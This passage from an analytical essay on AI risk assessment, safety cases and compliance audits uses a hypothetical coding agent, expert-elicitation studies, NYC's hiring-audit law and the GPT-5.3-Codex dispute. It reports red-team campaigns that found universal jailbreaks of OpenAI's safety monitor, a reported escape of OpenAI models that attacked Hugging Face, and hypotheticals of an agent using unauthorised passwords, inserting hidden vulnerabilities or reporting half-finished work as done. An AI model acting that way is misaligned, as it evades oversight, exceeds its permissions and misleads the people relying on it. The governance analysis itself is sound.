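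Assessors then identify hazards, using techniques that help them find more than the obvious ones. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each thing the system is meant to do. The coding agent, for example, is meant to edit the files that a task requires. Under "more", it might edit unrelated files. Under "less", it might repair half of a vulnerability and report the job as finished. In a failure mode and effects analysis, assessors start from the components and might ask how the agent's monitor could fail and what would happen next. With a fishbone diagram, they start from a bad outcome, such as stolen customer data, and work back to possible causes. They record the results in a risk register, which should also list their assumptions and methods.

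Assessors often analyse a hazard with an event tree, which follows a chain of events forward from its start. Suppose the agent writes an exploitable vulnerability into production code twice a year on average, human reviewers miss one in 100 of these, and attackers find and use one in 100 of those the reviewers miss. The expected number of breaches by this route is then 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year, or one every 5,000 years on average. The assessors then compare such figures with the criterion.

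Risk treatment comes after the assessment. Safety engineers rank treatments by expected reliability. A safer design ranks first, then guards and protective devices, then instructions to users. For the coding agent, the developer could remove its write access to production code, keep the access and add a monitor, or tell engineers which tasks not to give it. After any of these, the assessors must estimate the residual risk.

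Separating treatment from assessment stops an assessor from counting a safeguard before anyone knows it works. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI safeguards are recent and some have no sustained record in real use, so this separation matters more for AI than for most technologies. Treatment in the ISO sense also includes measures that do not reduce the harm. For example, a company could insure itself against a breach, which would reduce its own losses but not its customers' exposure.

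### Expected loss

The usual way to combine the estimates into one figure is to multiply the probability of each scenario by its severity and add up the results:

expected loss = Σ pᵢxᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of scenario i in a year and xᵢ is the loss if it happens. With invented figures for three of the coding agent's hazards, the sum looks like this:

| Hazard | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year |
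|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a shared repository | 1 in 200 | $100,000 | $500 |
| A hidden vulnerability leads to a breach | 1 in 5,000 | $50 million | $10,000 |
| The agent corrupts an update that goes to every customer | 1 in 100,000 | $5 billion | $50,000 |
| Total | | | $60,500 |

The expected loss is $60,500 a year, but the company would almost never lose that amount. In nearly every year it would lose nothing, and in a very bad year it could lose $5 billion, much of it other people's money. A manager who sees only the total might treat this risk like a software licence that costs $60,500 a year, even though the licence can't ruin anyone.

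Also, more than four-fifths of the total comes from the rarest hazard, for which the company has no data. If the true chance of that hazard is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the total rises to over $500,000.

For rare catastrophes, the chance that losses exceed some amount is more informative than the average loss. The coding agent's criterion already has this form, since it limits the chance of a serious breach.

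### What 3,000 clean test runs show

Tests are the obvious source for some of these probabilities. Suppose the developer runs the coding agent on 3,000 test tasks and sees no serious unauthorised action, such as using a password that nobody gave it permission to use. If the chance of such an action is p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a result would happen only 5% of the time:

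(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p ≈ 0.001

The tests give an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate of serious unauthorised actions per run. The agent will do a million tasks a year, so the tests do not rule out about 1,000 such actions a year. The true number might be zero, but 3,000 runs are too few to tell.

The developer's limit for a serious breach works out to one in a billion per task. To support that figure by testing alone, the developer would need about three billion runs without a failure, equivalent to 3,000 years of the agent's normal work.

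The developer could argue that its other safeguards will nearly always stop an unauthorised action from becoming a breach. But with 1,000 such actions a year, each would need to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a breach to keep the total risk within the limit. The developer would need separate evidence for that, because the test runs measured only how often the agent takes unauthorised actions.

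Even the bound of 1 in 1,000 depends on assumptions that the tests can't check, such as that the runs are independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs are 100 tasks with 30 small variations each, and the agent responds the same way to every variation of a task. The developer then has 100 independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 3%, or 30,000 actions a year.

The test runs must also resemble deployment. Suppose one real task in 100 exposes a stray password, which the agent always uses, and the testers didn't think to include one in their tests. They would see 3,000 clean runs, but in deployment the agent would take 10,000 unauthorised actions a year, ten times the supposed maximum. More test runs without a stray password wouldn't reveal the problem.

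Ziosi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a mismatch between tests and real use. Evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than it will have later. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the results. Real tasks also tend to have vague goals and involve other people and systems, which are hard to reproduce in tests. An assessor who wants to rely on the bound therefore has to use knowledge of the deployment to argue that the test tasks are a fair sample of the real ones.

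### Estimating the risk of AI misuse

The risk that criminals or terrorists will misuse a model also depends on how many of them there are, what they want and what obstacles they already face. Most developers avoid estimating these factors and instead set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they promise to add safeguards. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that a developer that never measures the risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough.

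They built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each one estimates the expected harm per year as a product of four factors:

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

A risk assessment can estimate an attack's chance of success by breaking the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assuming that the attacker must succeed at every step. If each step has a 90% chance given success at the one before, a six-step attack succeeds about 53% of the time. Raising each step's chance to 95% raises the overall chance to about 74%, so modest help at every step can make a large difference.

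They then have to work out how much an AI model changes each factor. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, relies on expert judgement for this because the link between a model's abilities and real-world risk is too complex to calculate. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked eleven experts about a single factor, the chance that a cybercrime group develops and deploys working malware. Murray and colleagues extended this to whole attacks. They described the hardest task that an AI model could solve on one of two cybersecurity benchmarks and asked what attackers with that model could do.

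For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess for each factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two. They discussed their reasons at a workshop and then estimated again. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used five experts simulated with the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5. One human expert checked the simulated answers for implausible values. The researchers then sampled repeatedly from the experts' ranges to get a distribution for the total harm.

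Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI of October 2025 raised expected harm above its level without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimate fell. They think this happened partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average. If so, part of the fall comes from the method rather than from AI's effect on attacks.

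The largest increase at that level of AI was in phishing, which depends on deceiving people. The researchers acknowledge that neither benchmark tests this skill. The simulated experts probably relied on general impressions of what AI can do and made little use of the benchmark scores.

On the one scenario that both panels judged, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help people set priorities. That is plausible where the same simulated experts judged all the options, because some of their errors may cancel out. It is less convincing when the errors differ between scenarios, as they seem to here.

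Evidence is even scarcer for biological attacks. Experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident data, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes, but biological estimates depend heavily on judgement. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models one narrow threat, a lone attacker or very small group who engineers a virus to start an epidemic. He estimates how many people have relevant training, what share of them could make a virus, what share would be caught or stopped, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic and how many people would then die.

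He compares today's risk with the risk in a future with no new safeguards, where AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates synthesise influenza and helps attackers plan. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters a broader question, about any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

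| Source | Annual chance at baseline | Annual chance with the stated AI abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (range 0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%) |
| Eleven reviewers of Righetti's report, median | 0.1% (range 0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (range 0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Williams and colleagues, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The agreement offers limited reassurance because the reviewers had Righetti's report when they answered, which may have anchored them, and Righetti co-wrote the larger survey. His 90% range for the AI scenario is also wide, running from 0.15% to 13%, a factor of more than 80.

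An expected loss also doesn't show whether harm is steady or concentrated in rare events. In the AI scenario, Righetti puts expected deaths at 14,000 a year. These deaths all come from attacks that take off, for which his central estimates are 2.5 million deaths and a chance of about 1% a year. In the other 99% of years, nobody dies from this cause. (The central estimates are medians from a simulation, so multiplying them doesn't give the expected deaths exactly.) Murray and colleagues suspect that rare, very damaging cyberattacks likewise account for much of the expected harm, and that experts find these hard to judge when asked for an average.

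### How good the experts' estimates are

Nobody can check a forecast of a 1% annual chance against a few years of history, but people can sometimes check the judgements that go into it. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised laboratory trial using AI models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results.

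The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with access to AI would complete all three tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. Virologists had the least accurate median forecast, at 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest at 16%, about three times the actual rate. The groups of forecasters were small, so their ranking is uncertain.

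The trial doesn't rule out that AI helps. According to *BioTIER* (2026), so many participants failed in both groups that the trial had limited power to detect an effect, and there were signs that AI helped with individual steps. Models have also improved since mid-2025. But the experts overestimated a success rate fivefold, and a laboratory success rate is much easier to judge than the number of people who would try to start an epidemic.

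The result also had little effect on the forecasters' estimates of the danger. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and nearly half of those who answered again didn't change their estimate. They may have been right not to, since novices' laboratory skill is only one of the things that affect the risk. The small change does suggest that an overall estimate of this kind depends on many judgements besides the ones researchers can test.

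### Coloured grids

Many organisations avoid such numbers by using a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each hazard goes into a cell coloured green, amber or red. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a matrix as one way to present an estimate.

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, published a well-known critique of these grids in 2008. Ziosi and colleagues cite him when they warn that risk scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when used to allocate resources. A small invented grid shows how this happens. Suppose a hazard counts as unlikely if its probability is below 1 in 1,000 a year, and as possible from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 10. Losses between $100,000 and $10 million count as moderate. A moderate loss is rated green if it is unlikely and amber if it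 is possible.

| Hazard | Chance per year | Loss | Colour | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,100 | $9 million | Green | About $8,200 |
| B | 1 in 900 | $110,000 | Amber | About $120 |
| C | 1 in 11 | $9 million | Amber | About $820,000 |

A manager who works through the amber hazards first will spend money on B before A, although A's expected loss is nearly 70 times as large. B and C look equally serious, although C's expected loss is almost 7,000 times as large. Finer bands would reduce these errors but not eliminate them, because hazards would still fall on either side of each boundary.

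The colours in a risk matrix also can't be added together. On this grid, each of the coding agent's twelve routes to a serious breach could be rated unlikely, even though their combined chance of up to 1 in 400 a year would be too high for that rating. An assessor can therefore turn an amber cell into several green ones by splitting one hazard into smaller ones, without making anything safer. A matrix is useful for sorting a long list of hazards and starting a discussion, but checking whether the total risk is below a limit requires the underlying numbers.

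### What the estimate leaves open

Even the most careful risk estimate leaves a decision-maker to judge whether the assessors have missed anything, whether their models are right, and how much risk is too much.

A scenario that nobody lists adds nothing to the expected loss, so assessors who search less thoroughly will tend to report a lower total. Techniques such as HAZOP help assessors find scenarios, but engineers developed them for bounded systems with predictable behaviour, and Ziosi and colleagues doubt how well they carry over to general-purpose AI. Published lists of AI risks can look complete when they are not. Databases of AI incidents rely mostly on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attracted attention. Murray and colleagues accept that their method does not cover entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack, and that their nine scenarios do not add up to the total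 risk of cyberattacks. Righetti leaves out anthrax and attacks by states, which he says need their own analysis.

The models behind the numbers also have to be justified. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's dangerous abilities, which may overstate the risk where safeguards hold. They also leave out most of what defenders might do in response. But they suspect that their simulated experts underestimate the total. These assumptions are reasonable for a first attempt, and the researchers are open about them. But since the errors point in different directions, a reader can't treat the result as a cautious upper limit or as a minimum.

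Finally, no estimate of a risk can show that the risk is acceptable. Other industries have set limits in advance for judging this. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration requires companies to keep the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

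Frontier AI has no such agreed figure. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), thresholds for rare and severe events are hard to set because reliable estimates are lacking. Righetti points out that the extra deaths in his AI scenario, which he values at about $100 billion a year, would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but this helps only readers who already accept that definition.

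Some developers avoid setting an absolute limit by assessing marginal risk, which is how much a new model adds to existing risk. This is sensible when the same help is freely available elsewhere, but the baseline can rise with each release. If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the risk left by the last one, ten releases can all pass while together multiplying the risk by about 2.6. Ziosi and colleagues discuss this as a "boiling frog" problem. They also find that developers rarely explain how to combine separate risks into an overall judgement, or whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a release. The EU's code of practice requires developers to give their reasons for going ahead, and a risk estimate alone doesn't provide those reasons.

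### Is a full risk assessment already a safety case?

A safety engineer could reply that these are only the faults of an incomplete assessment. If the coding agent's assessors argue that their list of hazards is complete, defend the models behind their numbers and justify the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, they have made a safety case: an argument, supported by evidence, that this agent is safe enough for this use in this network. On this view, AI researchers have borrowed a fashionable name for something risk engineers already know how to do, and have often left out the hard part, which is the hazard analysis needed to find the dangers a safety case should address.

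A document is a safety case because of its claim and argument, whatever its title, so a developer whose risk assessment contains both has no reason to write a second document. Risk assessment can also do more than list separate hazards, because fault trees and probability models can support a claim about total risk.

But few assessments of AI go that far. The two most detailed attempts here, by Murray and colleagues and by Righetti, assess types of attacker and levels of AI ability rather than one system in one setting. Righetti says his report does not directly inform decisions about AI, and Murray and colleagues' warning about their exact figures suggests the same about their work. A developer who cited either as proof that its model was safe enough would be making a claim that the researchers did not make.

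Missing work is easier to overlook in a risk assessment than in a safety case. The coding agent's assessors can produce a total that looks like a finished answer without arguing that their list is complete. If a safety case omits that argument, its conclusion has no support and a reviewer has grounds to reject it, but this is an advantage only if a reviewer checks.

The claim that a safety case is empty without hazard analysis is nearly right. Ziosi and colleagues count risk assessment results as part of the evidence for a safety case, but note that there is still little guidance on how to include them. They also warn that safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and may give a false sense of safety because they can't rule out unknown dangers. These problems apply equally to risk assessments, so they are no reason to prefer one to the other.

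One kind of argument does not need a complete list of hazards. If the developer removes the coding agent's write access to production code, it can argue that the agent can't alter that code directly, whatever might have led it to try. This covers causes that nobody thought of, which a sum over scenarios cannot do. But someone would first have to identify production code as a place where the agent could do harm, and the developer would still have to consider whether the agent could persuade an engineer to make the change.

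## What a compliance report establishes

The coding agent's developer could leave the probabilities aside and ask an auditor to check the agent against the company's frontier safety framework. Suppose the auditor confirms that the deployment meets all thirty requirements that apply to it. To conclude that the agent is safe enough, the developer still has to add a premise:

1. The deployment meets all thirty requirements.
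2. Any deployment of this agent in this network that meets the thirty requirements is safe enough.

Therefore, the deployment is safe enough.

The added premise is the sufficiency premise, and the auditor's work does not support it. The auditor read logs and interviewed staff to find out whether the developer did what the framework requires. Whether the framework's requirements are the right ones depends on what the agent could do in this network, which nobody asked the auditor to study.

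More auditing can't make up for doubt about whether the requirements are sufficient. Suppose a reader is 98% sure that the auditor got the facts right but only 70% sure that the requirements are enough. If the two doubts are independent, the reader can be about 69% confident in the argument. Another audit that removed all doubt about the facts would raise that to only 70%.

A failed requirement does not show that the agent is dangerous, either. If staff must log every session and miss one of 2,700 in a day, the developer has broken the rule, but the agent is hardly more dangerous than before.

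### A rule that does not reach the agent

Suppose one of the thirty requirements is that staff run a full set of safety tests before releasing any agent outside the company. The developer runs every test and then uses the agent only inside its own network. The auditor correctly records that the developer complied.

The developer would also have complied if it had run no tests, because the rule applies only to external releases and there hasn't been one. The tests it did run may be the wrong ones. People who write tests for external release worry about customers, so they might check whether a stranger can get the agent to write malware. They have less reason to check what the agent does with write access to the company's own code, which is the main danger here.

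If the developer does plan to release the agent after three months, the agent will have completed about 250,000 tasks inside the company before the rule applies. The company could fix the rule by changing "before release" to "before any use", but someone would first have to notice that internal use is hazardous.

### Requirements on outcomes, process and disclosure

How much the sufficiency premise has to carry depends on what the requirements are about.

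| Subject of the requirement | Example for the coding agent | What compliance proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The chance of a serious security breach must stay below 1 in 1,000 a year | The risk is within the limit | Whether the limit is right and covers every harm that matters |
| Process | Outside testers must attack the agent for two weeks before launch | The testers did the work | What they found, how good they were and what the developer did about it |
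| Disclosure | The developer must publish a summary of the test results | Outsiders can read the summary | Whether the results are good and the summary is complete |

A compliance report comes closest to a safety case when the requirement is an outcome, such as keeping risk below a set limit. If the developer has shown that the risk is below the limit, the sufficiency premise only has to be that the limit is low enough. But showing that the risk is below the limit takes the same evidence and argument as a safety case, so compliance with an outcome requirement is as hard to establish as safety.

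Checking that a developer followed a process is much easier than checking that its safeguards work, and a developer can follow the process whatever the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, describes two campaigns in which hired testers attacked the automated monitor meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. In one, they spent 1,375 hours looking for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past the safeguards on many different requests, and found six complete ones. In the other, they spent 2,151 hours and found 132 cases where the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK's AI Security Institute also built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts at each request, it worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests.

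All of this would satisfy a rule requiring the company to commission outside testing of its safeguards, and so would tests that found nothing. OpenAI decided that the remaining risk was low enough because jailbreaks are hard to find, and because it can still detect and ban people who use them and fix any that become public. That safety argument may be right, but a finding that the tests took place does not support it.

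Disclosure requirements give outsiders material for judging the system, so they help only if someone competent reads it and can act on it.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 attest

Customers who want assurance about an AI company may receive an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report. Both mainly cover the company's controls, meaning the procedures and technical measures it uses to manage its work.

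ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, impact assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. Unlike with ISO 31000, organisations can be certified against it. An independent body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks. The certificate covers a stated scope, such as the whole company or a single product line. The standard lists possible controls, but the organisation chooses which ones it needs, justifies leaving out the rest, and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A certificate therefore shows that a working system for managing AI existed within that scope at the time of the audit. The coding agent's developer could hold one while accepting a far higher chance of a breach than its customers would.

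In a SOC 2 report, a company describes its system and controls, and an independent accountant gives an opinion on them using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls were well designed on a given date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

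Accountants usually test a control on a sample. Suppose a person must approve every change the coding agent makes to production code, and the agent makes 100,000 changes in the period. If the accountant picks 25 at random and finds an approval for each, the 95% upper bound on the share of changes without approval is about 11%, or roughly 11,000 changes, by the same arithmetic as for the agent's test runs. If the company's software blocks every unapproved change, the accountant can cover all the changes by checking that one setting. Neither check shows whether the person read the code before approving it.

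These documents can still support parts of a safety case. If a developer has to show that nobody altered the agent between testing and deployment, a Type II report on its change controls is good evidence, provided the agent falls within the report's scope. A reader also has to check which certificate a company claims. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists SOC 2 Type II audits and certification to ISO 27001, a standard for information security, among the company's security measures, but mentions ISO 42001 only as one of the standards that inform its approach.

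### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published that framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties. It designed the framework to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI also keeps its older policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, which it describes in the announcement as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026).

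Judging OpenAI's compliance therefore requires asking both whether the new framework satisfies the law and whether OpenAI follows the framework. The document mostly helps answer the first question, since it describes procedures and does not report how OpenAI applied them to any one model. OpenAI reports that in model reports and system cards.

The framework's scope would matter a great deal in the case of the hypothetical coding agent. OpenAI applies the framework to models it has deployed externally, and to internal use only "in some cases", which it does not specify, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. Its definition of systemic risk includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A corrupted update that costs customers $5 billion would clearly count, but a $50 million breach might not.

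OpenAI sorts model abilities into three tiers for each of three risk areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. A model in the middle tier for loss of control could, for example, insert hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review. This is very close to the most likely way the coding agent could lead to a serious breach. But OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation.

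OpenAI's newer framework does not tie any tier to a particular safeguard or put a number on acceptable risk. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and relies partly on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a new tier. The Preparedness Framework has firmer commitments. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that it requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The newer framework has no matching pledge for its top tier, so an auditor has fewer commitments to check OpenAI against.

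OpenAI makes one commitment that comes close to a safety case. It promises to document why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding. A document that did this well would have a claim, an argument and an expiry condition. But an auditor checking compliance has to confirm only that a justification exists, so a poor one would pass.

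The EU's code leaves a similar gap. Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the code asks companies to justify their criteria for accepting risk but lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification. A company can therefore meet the requirements while disclosing little. She wants the regulator to publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers make such judgements, so that outsiders can compare and contest them. This would make the sufficiency premise easier to find, though it wouldn't make the judgements correct.

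### New York's audits of hiring software

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, as the world's first law requiring companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Vilda Vera Mayuga (2025), who heads the city agency that enforces the law, told the city council that employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates or employees about the tool.

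The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each race and gender group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. An employer who publishes that figure and gives the required notices has complied with Local Law 144, which requires employers to measure and disclose the disparity but not to reduce it. Other laws against discrimination may still apply. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

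Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city takes this to mean that the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, the most important one, or one that overrides the others. An employer who weights the software's score at 30% and two other factors at 35% each could conclude that the law doesn't apply.

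Employers published only nineteen audits in the first six months, according to a count by Groves and colleagues cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find 44 public reports covering 116 audits, and audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An employer that published no audit may have broken the law or may have decided that the law didn't cover it, and outsiders can't tell which.

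Enforcement depended on complaints, and PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reported that the agency had received none. The lack of complaints was weak evidence of compliance, since job applicants who don't know that software scored them have little reason to complain.

The New York State Comptroller later audited the agency, from July 2023 to June 2025 according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In December 2025 the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances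 of potential non-compliance, while the agency had found one. The 17 instances are unproven, but two public bodies applied the same rules to the same employers and got very different results, so even a finding of compliance depends heavily on who conducts the review. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### Whether AI companies kept their voluntary commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The commitments were too vague to check, so the researchers first rewrote them as 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

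The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a trained model. The average there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences against theft secret. Some of the companies also mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. High scores need careful interpretation too. One indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and a yes doesn't show how much power those teams have.

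The study is therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. Its main finding is that nobody set up a way to check the commitments when the companies made them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. An outsider could then tell whether a company had broken a commitment or had kept it without disclosing that it had.

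### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, disagreed about whether the release of GPT-5.3-Codex complied with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, even though the rules and most of the relevant facts were public. OpenAI released the model in February 2026, and it was the first that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under the framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without required safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work during internal use.

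The watchdog's accusation against OpenAI could have legal consequences because SB 53, California's AI safety law, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Fines could run into millions of dollars, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

The disagreement comes down to one conditional. Write H for "the model has High cybersecurity capability", L for "it has long-range autonomy", meaning that it can work independently over long periods, and G for "OpenAI must have the safeguards in place". The two readings are:

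The Midas Project: H → G

OpenAI: (H and L) → G

OpenAI conceded in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and could be read to mean that High capability alone was enough to require the safeguards. It said it had always meant them to apply only when High capability was combined with long-range autonomy, and promised to make this explicit. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

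OpenAI's case is weaker on autonomy than on wording. The company had no definitive evidence that the model's hacking ability was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. Yet it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it, while acknowledging that it had no robust tests for it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the wording.

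The other evidence in the system card is mixed. The US government's testers saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations.

Even if OpenAI is right that its policy did not require a formal report on safeguards against internal risks, the compliance finding would establish little about safety, because the model could still have needed such a report. OpenAI was already monitoring its internal use of the model and took the results as a sign that the model was unlikely to work against the company. But the monitoring happened after the fact, and OpenAI wrote that it would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report.

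No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the claim. In February, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, so the safeguards were required even under OpenAI's interpretation. But these were later models, so their behaviour doesn't settle what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

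California served a subpoena on OpenAI at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company in November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The state sued under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, so a court could find that OpenAI endangered or misled people without deciding how to read the disputed sentence.

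### The case for compliance

Compliance can still be an adequate substitute for a safety argument in some settings. People rightly rely on it for most dangerous products. For example, they buy kettles without asking for a structured argument that the kettle won't electrocute them.

A good rule set records what people learned from past accidents. In 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state wrote rules for building boilers, and within about a decade American engineers had a national code. An inspector today can check a boiler's plates and safety valve without knowing about Brockton or working out from first principles why boilers explode. A safety case written from scratch can omit a lesson that the rules would have required its author to apply.

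Checking compliance with rules also takes less time than reviewing a safety case. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. If an auditor needs three days to check the coding agent against thirty clear requirements, checking a new version every month would take 36 days of work a year. Because the requirements stay the same, the auditor can also compare each version with the last, and one company with another.

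A fixed rule is also harder to argue around. A company chooses its own argument for a safety case, and with a deadline and good writers it may find one for almost any release. If a rule forbids deploying the agent until a named person has tested its shutdown switch, a well-written argument can't replace the test. A regulator can also enforce such a rule more easily, because it only has to prove that the test didn't happen. To act on a bad safety case, it may have to persuade a judge that an expert argument is unsound.

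These advantages depend on precise rules and on someone who checks that they are followed. In New York, employers decided whether the rules applied, and the agency rarely checked. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the company that wrote the rule also interpreted it. These are failures of particular compliance regimes, and their designers could have avoided some of them. Johnston himself complained to Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it is honest and follows the plan while it is in force.

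The sufficiency premise is reasonable when many similar systems have run under the same rules for years, people have investigated the failures, and the new system and its setting closely resemble the old ones. The evidence for the premise is then the record of those earlier systems, such as the fact that compliant boilers rarely explode. The same reasoning supports ONR's reliance on general radiation rules for some familiar work.

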